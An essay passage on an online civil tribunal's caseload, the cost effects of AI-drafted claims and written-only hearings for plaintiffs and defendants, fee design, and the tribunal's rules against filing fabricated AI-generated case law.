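The tribunal numbers its decisions in order each year. In a talk about AI in the courts on 8 June, the lawyer Sookman (2026) cited number 854 for 2026. At that pace the tribunal would issue nearly 2,000 decisions in the year, not counting settled disputes. That is a useful service for a province of under six million people, but Los Angeles gets up to 15 times that number of default requests in debt cases alone.

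A defendant saves a lot of money by not having to attend a hearing. In the earlier example, ten weak claims for $1,500 each cost the defendant $3,200 when she drafted her own papers with AI and lost $150 in pay for each hearing. Without the hearings, they would cost her $1,700, nearly all of it from the one claim she loses.

But the plaintiff also saves a day. With AI drafting, the claim with a 10% chance of winning was worth minus $20 to him when a hearing meant losing a day's pay. Without the hearing, it is worth $130. A $125 fee, refunded only to winners, reduces that to about $18. Fees therefore matter more in a tribunal that doesn't require a day off work, and so do waivers for people who can't afford them.

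The tribunal handles nearly everything in writing, which also makes it easy to send it AI-generated arguments. Its rules now ban submitting non-existent cases and fabricated evidence, including material made with AI. In a 2026 decision, *Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy*, a person without a lawyer relied on cases that don't exist, and the tribunal disregarded the arguments based on them (Sookman). The other side may still have had to read and answer those arguments first.
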